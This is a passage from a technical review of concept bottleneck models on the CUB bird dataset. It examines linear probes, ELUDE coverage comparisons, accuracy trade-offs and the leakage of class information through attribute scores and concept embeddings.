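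### What the species reveals about the attributes

The bird labels are class-level, so the species determines all 112 of them. In *Now You See Me (CME)* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2020), a linear classifier given the true labels predicted the correct species for 96.4% of test images, and the 32 most important attributes were enough for over 96%. With per-image labels, the best model in Saralajew and colleagues' study reached only 37.5%.

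This changes the meaning of the 0.093. Koh and colleagues' standard network named the wrong species for 17.5% of images. If someone looked up the attributes of the species it named, and the species it confuses again shared 81% of their labels, the error would be

$$0.175 \times (1 - 0.81) \approx 0.033 .$$

That is about the same as the CBMs' error. The standard network thus appears to have nearly all the information needed to predict these labels, and the linear probe failed to extract it. The bird experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the network lacks attributes.

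A linear probe for an attribute can fail even when the network recognises every species. If four species lie at the corners of a square in feature space, and only two diagonally opposite species have black wings, a straight line can separate any one species from the rest, but it can't separate the two with black wings from the other two.

This problem shrinks as the number of features grows. Let $c_y$ be the average feature vector of species $y$. To give every species its correct label for attribute $j$, it is enough for the probe to solve

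$$v^\top c_y + a = 2m_j(y) - 1 \qquad \text{for all 200 species,}$$

where $m_j(y)$ is 1 if the species has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. With at least 199 features, a solution exists unless the averages happen to line up in a special way. Koh and colleagues apparently probed the narrow layer of 112 units, where no such guarantee exists. Many attributes may still be separable there, but probably with less room for differences between photographs of the same species.

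### A smaller gap in a wider layer

Kazhdan and colleagues found a smaller gap between probes and a CBM, using the same bird labels and the same network design, Inception-v3. Their method, concept-based model extraction (CME), fits a probe for each attribute at each layer and keeps the most accurate one. It reached an average F1 of 86.3%, while probes on the last convolutional block alone reached 85.9%. They measured 92% for the CBM published by Koh and colleagues. The gap therefore falls from about 15 points to about 6, even though the probes were trained on only 15 labelled photographs per species.

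The last convolutional block supplies 2,048 features, more than enough for a probe to give each of 200 species any combination of labels. The better result could therefore mean either that the network detects wings and beaks more accurately than the earlier probe suggested, or that the species is easier to identify from these features. Repeating both comparisons with per-image labels would help separate the two explanations.

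Kazhdan and colleagues also trained a second model to reproduce the network's species predictions from the probes' attribute predictions. It matched 74.4% of them, and they conclude that the network must also use information beyond the named attributes. This conclusion is less certain because, in their own comparison, Koh and colleagues' CBM matched 77.5% of the network's predictions without being trained to imitate it. Two accurate classifiers agree whenever both are right, so a useful baseline would be how often two separately trained standard networks agree.

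Their experiments with generated images give clearer evidence about what a network keeps. The images show simple white shapes that vary in size, rotation and position. One network learned to name the shape, and another to name the combination of shape and size. Both classified every test image correctly. CME could recover the attributes that each task required, but did poorly on the others. The networks seem to have kept the information required for their tasks and discarded much of the rest, as Bau and colleagues had suggested for single units.

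### Removing the units that carry attributes

Escorcia, Niebles and Ghanem (2015), in *On the Relationship between Visual Attributes and Convolutional Networks*, tested whether an object classifier needs the units from which its attributes can be read. They used AlexNet, trained on 1,000 kinds of object, and 9,600 images with labels for 25 attributes such as "furry", "metallic" and "round". For each attribute $j$, they looked for a sparse set of weights $w_j$ over all of the network's roughly 660,000 internal values $x_i$:

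$$\min_{w_j} \sum_i \big(w_j^\top x_i - l_{ij}\big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w_j \rVert_1 \leq \mu ,$$

where $l_{ij}$ is the label of image $i$. A smaller $\mu$ forces more weights to zero. The units that keep a non-zero weight are the "attribute centric nodes".

On new images, these predictions had an average AUC of 89.0%, so attributes are quite easy to read from a network trained only on objects. Linear classifiers that used just one of the top three layers scored almost as high (86.9% to 87.7%). Most of the weight was in those three layers, though lower layers also mattered, especially for colours such as blue and orange. Newer networks also contain such attributes. *Scalable Visual Attribute Extraction through Hidden Layers of a Residual ConvNet* (Baloian, Murrugarra-Llerena and Saavedra, 2021) recognised colours and textures with over 93% accuracy from the hidden layers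 of a ResNet50 trained on objects.

Escorcia and colleagues then set the selected units to zero and measured how often the correct object was still among the network's top five predictions. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen units from each layer. Removing the attribute units reduced accuracy more than removing random units did, with a difference of over 20 percentage points in some cases. At larger values of $\mu$, the selected set included more than 80% of the units in two of the fully connected layers, and the network could no longer recognise objects.

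They also removed the units for a few attributes at a time. Without the units for black, brown and furry, the score for the indri, a furry lemur, fell by 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score for one breed of retriever fell by 0.38. Bathtubs and chains became slightly easier to recognise. Without the units for green, red, orange and yellow, the score for butternut squash fell by 0.50 and the score for pomegranate fell by 0.42. But the score for the American chameleon, a lizard that is often bright green, rose by 0.05.

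These results are stronger evidence than a probe alone that the network uses the attributes, because removing units changes its predictions. But a unit that helps to predict "furry" may respond to dogs in general, and removing it would then harm the recognition of dogs even if the network never used fur. The candidate units also included the output layer, which has one unit per class. If the experiment removed the retriever unit because it helps to predict "furry", part of the drop in accuracy on retrievers would come from deleting their own class score. A better control would remove units that are equally active and useful for recognising objects, but uninformative about the attributes.

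### Newer networks

Nobody seems to have repeated Koh and colleagues' comparison using the stronger pretrained networks of 2025 and 2026. The recent results use different attributes, labels and measures, so it isn't clear whether the gap has narrowed.

De Santis and colleagues provide the closest evidence for standard networks. They extracted attributes from the features of a ResNet18 bird classifier. A linear layer reached an average AUC of 90.0% for these attributes on test images, and 79.1% for the hardest tenth. On ImageNet the average was 88.9%. A competing method that takes its bird attributes from a language model reached 62.0%. This fits the idea that networks learn visual properties people can name, but not necessarily those on a list prepared in advance. The difference may also come from the labels, because the two methods used different models to label their images, and nobody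 checked either set of labels against a complete set of human labels.

The large pretrained networks CLIP and DINOv2 represent some attributes more clearly than others. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) found that CLIP focused on the right object most reliably when the attribute was a colour, followed by shape and material, then size and position. According to *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026), DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled images, separates categories well but is weak on attributes that people mention in captions.

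*Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences* (2026) tests how well the top ten photographs a model retrieves match a requested wing colour, bill shape or breast pattern. It uses CUB's per-image labels, which prevent the species look-up. CLIP without further training scored between about 35 and 52, where a perfect ranking scores 100. Adapting it using DINOv2 added at most about one point. These scores suggest that fine bird attributes do not dominate CLIP's general measure of similarity, but a probe trained for one attribute might still detect it.

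Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tested six pretrained vision transformers, including CLIP and DINOv2, on generated scenes with known properties, such as the positions of objects. Training had given the networks' features more structure than random features have, but the scene properties explained much less of the variation in those features than they would in a simple linear code.

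### When a probe succeeds or fails

Even an untrained network can pass a probe test. In a simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues fed two numbers through fixed random functions and then through a network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly.

They therefore also measured the reverse, the share of the variation in the features $f$ that the known properties $z$ explain:

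$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - Wz(x) - \mu \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E}f \rVert^2},$$

where $W$ and $\mu$ are the best linear fit. Suppose a network has 100 independent features that vary equally, and one of them tracks wing colour exactly. A probe reads the colour perfectly, but the colour explains only 1% of the variation. In the simulation, the reverse measure levelled off at about 0.2 for wide random networks and was 0.99 for a network trained with a strong penalty on its weights. A low value doesn't show that the attribute is unused, since the last layer could give that one feature a very large weight. A high value doesn't show use either, because the last layer could ignore the features that vary most.

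Failed probes can be just as misleading. Kazhdan and colleagues applied an older method, linear probes on position-averaged values from the last convolutional layer, to their network that named every shape correctly. A model built on these probes matched only 24.5% of the network's answers, while CME, which could read other layers, matched all of them. The network did represent shape, but not in a form the older method could read. *Examining CNN Representations with respect to Dataset Bias* (2017) likewise describes convolutional networks' representations of attributes as highly non-linear. Linear probes can also fail when a network represents more attributes than its features have dimensions, because the attributes' directions then overlap.

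A more flexible probe might recover such attributes, but it could also compute them itself. With enough capacity and labels, a probe could learn to detect red wings from raw pixels, so its success would not be evidence that the network had represented them.

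## Does a concept bottleneck model rely on attributes more than a standard network?

Ramaswamy and colleagues made the most direct comparison by applying ELUDE to one CBM and one standard network trained on the same birds. Using attribute labels, they reproduced slightly more of the CBM's predictions than the standard network's, and concluded that the standard network relies less on attributes. However, the difference is small, and learning from attribute labels is not the only difference between the two networks.

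### The bird experiment

The CBM was a jointly trained model published by Koh and colleagues, with the weight on attribute errors, $\lambda$, set to 1. The standard network was a ResNet18. Both had been trained on CUB's training images, so Ramaswamy and colleagues used the 5,794 test images for the explanations, split in the same proportions as the scene photographs.

| | CBM | Standard ResNet18 |
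|---|---|---|
| Predictions reproduced from attribute labels | 29.4% | 26.6% |
| Added directions needed to reproduce about 80% | 8 | 32 |
| Where the added directions come from | 112 attribute scores | 512 general features |

The introduction to *ELUDE* gives 16 directions for the CBM, but the detailed results and the appendix both give 8.

The penalty on attribute weights was much weaker than in the scene experiments, with $C = 0.4$ instead of 0.01. Under the same condition as for the scenes, the sum for a positive weight must reach $1/0.4 = 2.5$. An attribute can therefore count in favour of a species if it appears in as few as three of the fitting photographs that the network assigned to that species. With about 17 fitting photographs per species, many attributes can meet this threshold, so the penalty is probably not the main reason for the low coverage.

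The 29.4% means that the annotators' yes-or-no labels often lead to a different species than the model's scores do. It doesn't mean that the other predictions bypass the attributes, because every prediction of a CBM comes from its attribute scores. Ramaswamy and colleagues think the difference arises because the scores are continuous. They cite an experiment in which Koh and colleagues converted the scores to probabilities before the last layer, which raised the species error from 19.9% to 22.4%. But probabilities are continuous too, and a 2.5-point increase in error explains little of the gap between 29.4% and over 80%.

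### Could the gap be chance?

The final count used about 1,159 photographs. The attribute labels matched the CBM on about 341 of them and the standard network on about 308. If the two results came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.294 \times 0.706}{1159} + \frac{0.266 \times 0.734}{1159}} \approx 0.019,$$

or 1.9 percentage points. The gap of 2.8 points is 1.5 times as large. A 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 6.5 points, so it includes the possibility of no difference.

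If both counts used the same photographs, a paired calculation is more accurate. Let $b$ be the share of photographs on which the labels match only the CBM, and $c$ the share on which they match only the standard network. The standard error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{1159}} .$$

The difference $b - c$ is 2.8 percentage points, but Ramaswamy and colleagues don't report $b$ and $c$ separately. If matches for one network were unrelated to matches for the other, $b + c$ would be about 40%, and the standard error would again be 1.9 points. The gap would be statistically significant at the 5% level if $b + c$ were below about 24%.

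That is possible because two accurate networks often give the same answer. In Kazhdan and colleagues' comparison, a CBM and a standard network agreed on 77.5% of bird photographs. If the same attribute model explained both networks, it could match one and miss the other only where they disagreed, which is at most 22.5% of photographs. However, ELUDE fits a separate attribute model to each network, and with so few photographs per species, the two attribute models may often disagree. The gap could therefore be significant or not, and a list of the matches for each photograph would show which.

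Even a significant result would apply only to these two trained networks. Retraining either the CBM or the ResNet18 from a different random starting point would change some of its predictions. When Koh and colleagues repeated their training, the species error had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points for the joint model and 0.4 for the standard one. Coverage could vary more, because two networks can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested only one network of each kind, so they couldn't measure this variation.

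### Which labels produced these figures

*ELUDE* doesn't state whether the bird explanations used per-image or class-level labels. Its method description refers to labels "annotated for each image", and the low coverage also suggests per-image labels. When Kazhdan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the class-level labels, it classified 96.4% of images correctly. An attribute model that accurate would match almost all of a network's correct predictions, and both networks were probably right on about three quarters of the photographs or more. A smaller fitting set and a penalty on the weights would lower the coverage, but probably not to below 30%.

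This is an inference, and the number of attributes is some evidence against it. Ramaswamy and colleagues say they reached 112 attributes by removing those found in fewer than 10 images. That rule would probably keep far more than 112, because the test set has about 29 photographs per species, so an attribute shown in most photographs of even one species would pass. Koh and colleagues required 10 species instead of 10 images, and their rule does give 112. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore probably reused that list, and they might have reused the class-level labels too.

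If the test used per-image labels, it put the CBM at a disadvantage, because the CBM had learned class-level labels. The two sets of labels differ on about 20 of the 112 attributes for an average photograph, so even a CBM that had learned its training labels perfectly could get low coverage.

The best available yardstick is the 37.5% from Saralajew and colleagues, the accuracy with which per-image labels predict the true species. The two experiments differ in several ways:

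| | ELUDE | Labels to species |
|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | the network's answer | the true species |
| Photographs for fitting | about 3,476 | 4,796 |
| Photographs for testing | about 1,159 | 5,794 |
| Type of model | linear, with few attributes | small neural network |

The coverage figures are 78% and 71% of this yardstick, even though ELUDE used fewer photographs and a simpler model, so the labels predict the networks' answers only somewhat less well than they predict the species itself. Most of the gap between the coverage figures and 100% therefore seems to come from the labels, and is weak evidence about either network.

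### What the bottleneck costs in accuracy

A network's accuracy also affects its coverage. Koh and colleagues compared the accuracy of CBMs and standard networks on birds and knee x-rays. The x-ray error is the root mean square error on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | Birds: wrong species | X-rays: error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 0.418 |
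| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Standard network without the narrow layer | 17.3% | 0.443 |
| Standard network with attributes as an extra task | 16.2% | 0.425 |

The joint bird model in this table used $\lambda = 0.01$, so it is not the one Ramaswamy and colleagues explained. For the published figures, Koh and colleagues chose the setting that gave the best species accuracy while still predicting attributes well.

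The last model learns to predict attributes alongside the species, but its species prediction doesn't have to pass through the attribute scores. It made the fewest mistakes on birds. Training on attribute labels can therefore help a network learn useful visual features even if its predictions don't depend on attribute scores, while forcing every decision through 112 scores lowers accuracy.

On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential CBM needed only about a quarter of the training data to perform as well as the standard network. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified linear problem, in which $k$ attributes determine the answer apart from random noise and the image has $d$ dimensions. Let $R$ be the independent CBM's extra error from limited data, divided by the standard model's. With many training examples,

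$$R \leq 1 - \Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big)\,\frac{v_y}{v_y + v_c},$$

where $v_y$ is the variance of the noise in the answers and $v_c$ that of the noise in the attributes. If $k/d = 0.1$, $v_y = 4$ and $v_c = 1$, the bound is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.28$, so the CBM has at most 28% of the standard model's extra error. The advantage shrinks as the attributes become noisier. The formula also assumes that the attributes are complete, so it doesn't cover birds that differ in ways the 112 attributes leave out.

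### Accuracy as a rival explanation

Suppose that a network names the right species for a share $a$ of the photographs. Let $q$ be the share of its correct predictions that the labels reproduce, and $r$ the same share for its wrong predictions. Then

$$\text{coverage} = a\,q + (1-a)\,r .$$

For a rough estimate, we can take $r$ as zero and $q$ as 37.5%, which assumes that the labels do equally well on easy and hard photographs. A network with 80% accuracy would then have a coverage of 30%, whether it used the beak, the background or anything else. This is close to the CBM's 29.4%, so the CBM's coverage is weak evidence that it relies on attributes at all.

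By the same estimate, accuracy would explain the whole 2.8-point gap in coverage only if the CBM were about 7.5 points more accurate than the ResNet18. *ELUDE* reports neither network's accuracy. The accuracy of the CBM with $\lambda = 1$ was probably between the sequential model's 75.7% and the joint model's 80.1% in the table, because a larger $\lambda$ brings a joint model closer to a sequential one. The ResNet18 in De Santis and colleagues' experiments was 76.7% accurate. If the one in *ELUDE* was similar, the CBM was at most about 3.4 points more accurate, which would explain at most 1.3 of the 2.8 points. If it was less accurate, the difference in accuracy could explain more of the gap.

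The networks also differ in convolutional design, since the bird models of Koh and colleagues use Inception-v3 rather than ResNet18. A fairer comparison would train the same design with and without attribute labels. Koh and colleagues had such a pair, because their standard network has the same narrow layer of 112 units as the CBM. The most informative photographs would be those on which the two networks give different answers, because when the answers match, any difference in coverage can come only from the fitted explanations.

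### Eight directions against thirty-two

The two networks differ more in the number of added directions than in coverage, and Ramaswamy and colleagues treat this as further evidence that the standard network relies less on attributes. But the directions come from different layers. They combine general visual features in the standard network and attribute scores in the CBM, so even the part of the CBM that ELUDE leaves unlabelled comes from units with attribute names.

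The number of directions needed also depends on how tightly each species clusters in the feature space. In principle, two directions are enough for 200 species. Place the species at equal distances around a circle, so that species $y$ has the angle $\theta_y$, and let the network place each photograph at some angle $\varphi$ on the same circle. The linear score

$$\cos\theta_y \cos\varphi + \sin\theta_y \sin\varphi = \cos(\varphi - \theta_y)$$

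is highest for the nearest species. Neighbouring species are 1.8 degrees apart, so this works if every photograph lies within 0.9 degrees of its own species. If the photographs are more spread out, the classifier needs more directions to keep the species apart.

Class-level labels encourage tight clusters because they give all photographs of a species the same 112 target values. A CBM could therefore need fewer directions than a standard network even if it recognised each species from its background. One could test this by counting how many directions each network needs when the explanation uses no attribute labels. If the CBM still needed far fewer, its lower count with attribute labels would be weak evidence that it relies more on attributes.

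With four added directions, some of the CBM's directions already matched particular species. Photographs of roadrunners had the highest values along one direction, and photographs of scissor-tailed flycatchers had the lowest. Rock wrens were at the low end of another. The attribute labels alone had not reproduced any predictions of these three species. The standard network's four directions still mixed several themes. This difference is consistent with the CBM's features forming tighter clusters, but the evidence comes from looking at a few photographs with extreme values.

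### Which attributes matter

Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared their explanation with the CBM's own last layer. For each species, they listed the ten attributes with the largest weights in the explanation and the ten with the largest weights in the last layer. The two lists shared two attributes on average. Two random lists of ten out of 112 attributes would share an average of $10 \times 10/112 \approx 0.9$ attributes, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce, but still small.

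The two sets of weights are hard to compare, so such a low overlap doesn't prove that the CBM uses its attribute scores for something else. Crows have black wings, a black back and a black nape. A penalty that favours short lists may keep only one of these attributes, while the CBM's last layer can spread its weight over all three. The weights also depend on the scale of the scores. If one attribute's scores are ten times as large as another's, it can have the same influence with a tenth of the weight. Multiplying each weight by the typical spread of its score would give a better ranking.

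For each network, the appendix of *ELUDE* lists the ten attributes that most often had one of the largest weights for a species. Buff eyes come first in both lists, with 69 species for the CBM and 62 for the standard network. Nine of the ten attributes appear in both lists, which suggests that the explanations reflect the birds and their labels more than any difference between the networks.

However, seven of the eleven different names are not among the usual 112 attributes: buff eyes, orange bills, orange crowns, spatulate (spoon-shaped) bills, swallow-like shapes, eye rings and bills longer than the head. PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*, part of a software library for building such models, lists all 312 attributes in order and marks the 112, leaving these seven unmarked. The list in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the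 Answer?* (2025) also omits spatulate beaks, though it includes dagger, hooked seabird, all-purpose and cone beaks.

Each of the eleven names comes immediately before an attribute that does belong to the 112. If the names were random, this would happen about once in 80,000 cases. Someone probably counted positions from zero but looked up the names in a list numbered from one. Replacing each name with the next one in the list changes buff eyes to a bill about as long as the head, orange bills to black bills, and spatulate bills to all-purpose bills.

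If only the printed names are wrong, the coverage figures are unaffected. If the error also changed which labels went into the explanation, the CBM's coverage would have been measured partly on the wrong attributes and could be too low. The first is more likely, because spatulate bills are too rare to be among the ten largest weights for 45 species. Either way, the printed names do not reliably show which attributes matter to the networks.

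### Later evidence

A limited search found no replication of this comparison or published criticism of it. The closest later work, a 2026 audit by Saralajew and colleagues, examines where the accuracy of CBMs comes from but doesn't measure the coverage of a standard network.

Existing joint CBMs would allow a better comparison. They use ResNet18, the same design as the standard network in *ELUDE*. One version learned from class-level labels and classified species with 72.6% accuracy, while another learned from per-image labels and reached 58.2%. Applying ELUDE to the per-image version would remove the mismatch between the labels a CBM learns from and the labels ELUDE uses to explain it. That version's lower accuracy would tend to reduce its coverage, so a fair test would compare it with a standard ResNet18 of similar accuracy.

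## What besides the named attributes passes through a concept bottleneck?

A CBM computes every prediction from its attribute scores, yet when Ramaswamy and colleagues tested one CBM, annotators' yes-or-no labels reproduced only 29.4% of its predictions. The scores must therefore differ from the labels in ways that affect the predictions. Some differences are mistakes by the model or the annotators. Others are leakage, meaning class information that the attribute scores, or values beside them, carry beyond what the named attributes express. For example, a "red wing" score can be high for every red-winged bird, and its exact value can still indicate which species is in the photograph.

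### Four species, two attributes

An invented example shows how this works. Four species are equally common. A and B have red wings and straight beaks, while C and D have plain wings and curved beaks. A CBM gives their photographs these scores:

| Species | Label "red wing" | Label "curved beak" | Score "red wing" | Score "curved beak" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
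| C | 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The labels cannot separate A from B or C from D, so a model that receives only the labels is right at most half the time. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 gives the correct label in all eight cases, so the CBM's attribute accuracy is 100%. But the "red wing" score $r$ has a different value for each species. If $m_y$ is the value for species $y$ in the table, the linear class score

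$$s_y = m_y\, r - \tfrac{1}{2} m_y^2$$

is highest for the species whose value is closest to $r$. The class predictor can therefore name all four species correctly.

Joint training favors this arrangement. Suppose the "red wing" score starts at 0.95 for both A and B and at 0.05 for both C and D. The class predictor can then do no better than assign each of two species a probability of one half, giving a class error of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Moving B to 0.65 and C to 0.35 raises the attribute error on their photographs from $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$ to $-\ln 0.65 \approx 0.43$, an average increase of 0.19 over the four species. The class error can then fall almost to zero if the class predictor's weights are large enough. The total error therefore falls if $0.19\,\lambda < 0.69$, which holds for any $\lambda$ below about 3.7, including the $\lambda = 1$ used for the CBM in *ELUDE*.

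A larger $\lambda$ makes the differences smaller but does not necessarily remove them. Scores of 0.95 and 0.94 can also separate A from B, and they raise the average attribute error by only about 0.005. In real photographs, scores vary from image to image, which limits how small a useful difference can be.

Experimental results are consistent with this reasoning. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained CBMs with different values of $\lambda$ on generated and real data. Leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose, but it levelled off above zero, and with $\lambda$ above about 10 the models often learned the classes poorly. Models that pass on unbounded logits also leaked more than those that pass on probabilities. Removing attributes from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear class predictor increased it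 in 7 of 9 comparisons where the true rule from attributes to classes was not linear. In both situations, the scores have to make up for something missing from the labels or the class predictor.

Sequential training doesn't reward the attribute predictor for encoding extra class information in its scores, because the predictor never receives the class error. The scores can still carry such information. If species B has duller wings than species A, the network may be less certain about B's wing attributes, and a class predictor fitted to these scores can use the difference.

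### Early evidence and binary scores

Researchers described the problem soon after Koh and colleagues revived the design. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that continuous scores let the class predictor exploit information about the class or about other attributes. In the same year, Margeloiu and colleagues used maps of influential pixels to show that an accurate attribute predictor can depend on more than the features of that attribute. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues worked on two remedies: binary scores, which discard the exact values, and a side channel, which carries the missing information separately.

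Binary scores would solve the problem in the example, because A and B would both receive 1 for "red wing". However, systematic mistakes can also reveal the species. If the model always gives species B a 1 for "curved beak", the pair (1, 1) identifies B, though one label in eight is wrong. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage through binary scores too, though less of it.

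Parisini and colleagues, by contrast, treat CBMs with binary scores as free of leakage by definition. The two positions are compatible because Parisini and colleagues train their binary models independently. Each class predictor is fitted to the true attribute labels, where (1, 1) never appears with species B, so it cannot learn to use the mistake to identify that species.

### Concept embedding models

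A concept embedding model (CEM), a design from 2022, gives each attribute a list of numbers instead of a single score. For attribute $i$, the network computes a vector $v_i^+$ for "present", a vector $v_i^-$ for "absent" and a probability $p_i$. The class predictor receives the mixture

$$v_i = p_i\, v_i^+ + (1 - p_i)\, v_i^- .$$

A person inspecting the model sees only $p_i$, and the attribute error in training also applies only to $p_i$. The vectors can therefore contain almost anything that helps predict the class. In the four-species example, a CEM could show a probability of 1 for "red wing" on both A and B while giving the class predictor the vector $(1, 0)$ for A and $(1, 1)$ for B. The CEM that Saralajew and colleagues tested on birds uses 16 numbers per attribute, so its class predictor receives 1,792 numbers while a user sees 112.

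The accuracy of CEMs depends surprisingly little on the attribute list. Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment in which the CEM's designers removed up to 90% of the bird attributes from training and found almost the same species accuracy. Their own measurements show that CEMs also differ from ordinary CBMs in that stronger attribute supervision makes each vector more informative about the other attributes as well as its own.

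### What probes recover from the scores

Saralajew and colleagues measured how much of a model's species accuracy is available in the scores a user can see. They trained a joint CBM and a CEM on CUB, each with three random starting points, and fitted linear probes that predict the species from different parts of the trained models. If $A_{\text{model}}$ is a model's own accuracy and the other terms are probe accuracies, their three gaps are

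$$\Delta_{\text{bypass}} = A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{scores}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{encoding}} = A_{\text{scores}} - A_{\text{rounded}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{embedding}} = A_{\text{vectors}} - A_{\text{scores}} .$$

The bypass gap is the accuracy that a probe cannot recover from the continuous scores. The encoding gap is the accuracy lost by rounding the scores to yes or no. The embedding gap, which exists only for the CEM, is the extra accuracy of a probe that uses the hidden vectors.

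| | CBM, class-level labels | CEM, class-level labels | CBM, per-image labels | CEM, per-image labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own species accuracy (%) | 72.6 | 76.9 | 58.2 | 67.5 |
| Probe on continuous scores (%) | 69.0 | 69.7 | 57.2 | 52.2 |
| Probe on rounded scores (%) | 68.5 | 69.5 | 52.1 | 38.8 |
| Probe on hidden vectors (%) | – | 75.0 | – | 68.6 |
| Bypass gap (points) | 3.6 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 15.3 |
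| Encoding gap (points) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 13.5 |
| Embedding gap (points) | – | 5.3 | – | 16.3 |

The CEM trained on per-image labels is the clearest case of information bypassing the scores. Predicting the class from its rounded scores alone gives 38.8% accuracy, about the same as the 37.5% from human labels. The full model reaches 67.5%, and a probe on its hidden vectors recovers all of that accuracy. The yes-or-no attributes that a user can read therefore account for little more than half of the model's accuracy.

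The CBM's bypass gap needs a different explanation, because its class predictor receives only the scores. With per-image labels, the gap is 1.0 point, less than the variation between training runs. With class-level labels, it is 3.6 points. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that part of this larger gap may arise because the class predictor was trained together with the rest of the network, while the probe was trained afterwards. They therefore warn against comparing the CBM's gap directly with the CEM's.

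A linear probe may also miss information that the scores contain in a nonlinear form. Saralajew and colleagues argue that the probe is good enough because the same procedure recovers nearly all of the CEM's accuracy from its vectors. That shows the fitting works, but a linear probe could still be adequate for the vectors and miss class information in the scores. A small neural network fitted to the scores would test this.

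The encoding gap is small for class-level labels because each species has its own label list, which rounded scores can still match. Saralajew and colleagues tested this by rounding the CEM's scores and choosing the species with the closest list. On average, the rounded scores differed from that list in only about 4 of 112 entries. The chosen species was correct for 70.5% of photographs and matched the CEM's prediction for 79.5%. The 79.5% agreement is a kind of coverage, computed from the model's scores instead of human labels, and it leaves about a fifth of the CEM's predictions unexplained.

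With per-image labels, a probe on the CBM's rounded scores still reaches 52.1% accuracy, almost 15 points more than a probe on human labels. The difference could come from leakage, since the rounded scores might contain species-specific mistakes, or from the CBM detecting attributes more reliably than the annotators did. The probes cannot distinguish these explanations because they measure how much class information the scores contain, not which part of the photograph it came from.

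### How class information enters the scores

To study where the information comes from, Saralajew and colleagues trained models of different designs. Most were trained only on class-level attribute labels, without the class error. The researchers then froze the attribute scores and fitted a linear probe to predict the species from those scores alone, so no other information about the image could reach the probe.

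They mainly varied how much of the photograph each internal feature can depend on. In ResNet50, a feature can depend on most or all of the image. BagNet, a related network, limits each feature to a small square patch. At every position $(u, v)$, the model compares a feature vector $z_i(u,v)$ with a learned vector $p_i$ for attribute $i$, and the score is the best match anywhere in the image:

$$s_i(x) = \max_{u,v}\; \frac{z_i(u,v)^\top p_i}{\lVert z_i(u,v)\rVert\, \lVert p_i \rVert} .$$

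| Features depend on | Training | Attribute accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from the scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | attributes only | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| Patches of 33 × 33 pixels | attributes only | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| Patches of 17 × 17 pixels | attributes only | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| Patches of 9 × 9 pixels | attributes only | 76.2 | 15.9 |
| Patches of 33 × 33 pixels | attributes and species | 70.6 | 55.0 |

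The images are 224 pixels wide, so even the largest patches, at 33 pixels, cover only about 2% of the picture. With these patches, species accuracy falls from 72% to 43%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the class information in ResNet50's scores comes from outside a local patch. That is too strong for the 33-pixel patches, because the drop in accuracy, though large, is less than half. The photographs were cropped around the bird, so much of the missing context is probably the rest of the bird, not its habitat.

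Smaller patches also make the attributes harder to recognise. A patch of 9 × 9 pixels can show the colour of a wing but not its shape, and attribute accuracy drops along with species accuracy. The fall to 16% therefore reflects both less leakage and worse attribute detection, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

Joint training gives clearer evidence because the patches stay the same size. Adding the class error raises species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowers attribute accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, as the four-species example predicts for a small $\lambda$. The result also shows that local features can support species accuracy above 43%.

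Joint training doesn't always reduce attribute accuracy this much. The joint CBM in the probe experiment, whose features can depend on the whole image, still got 94.8% of class-level labels right. Predicting the species and predicting its attributes apparently conflict more when the features come from small patches.

The researchers suspected that sharing one feature vector among all attributes would help class information spread, but sharing lowered species accuracy from 72% to 65% with ResNet50 and from 43% to 21% with the 33-pixel patches. They think the drop comes from the scoring rule, under which one vector cannot closely match several different attributes at the same spot.

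The length of the feature vector may be another route. In a standard CBM, ignoring constants, the score is

$$s_i(x) = w_i^\top f(x) = \lVert w_i \rVert\, \lVert f(x) \rVert \cos\theta_i ,$$

so a longer vector $f(x)$ pushes all 112 scores further from zero at once, whatever the bird looks like. When Saralajew and colleagues fixed the lengths of both vectors, species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%, while attribute accuracy barely changed. They take this as evidence that length carries class information. Limiting every score to the range from −1 to 1 may also make the class predictor harder to train, so the collapse is not a measurement of leakage.

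The most restricted design, with 33-pixel patches and no class error, reaches 43% species accuracy with class-level labels and 25% with per-image labels. Saralajew and colleagues describe both as close to the 37.5% from human labels and infer that the scores now carry about as much class information as the annotations. The two results are 18 percentage points apart, so counting both as close to 37.5% is a weak test of that claim. They acknowledge that they didn't test every combination of design choices, that BagNet and ResNet50 may differ in more than patch size, and that results from CUB may not apply to other datasets.

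### Measuring leakage

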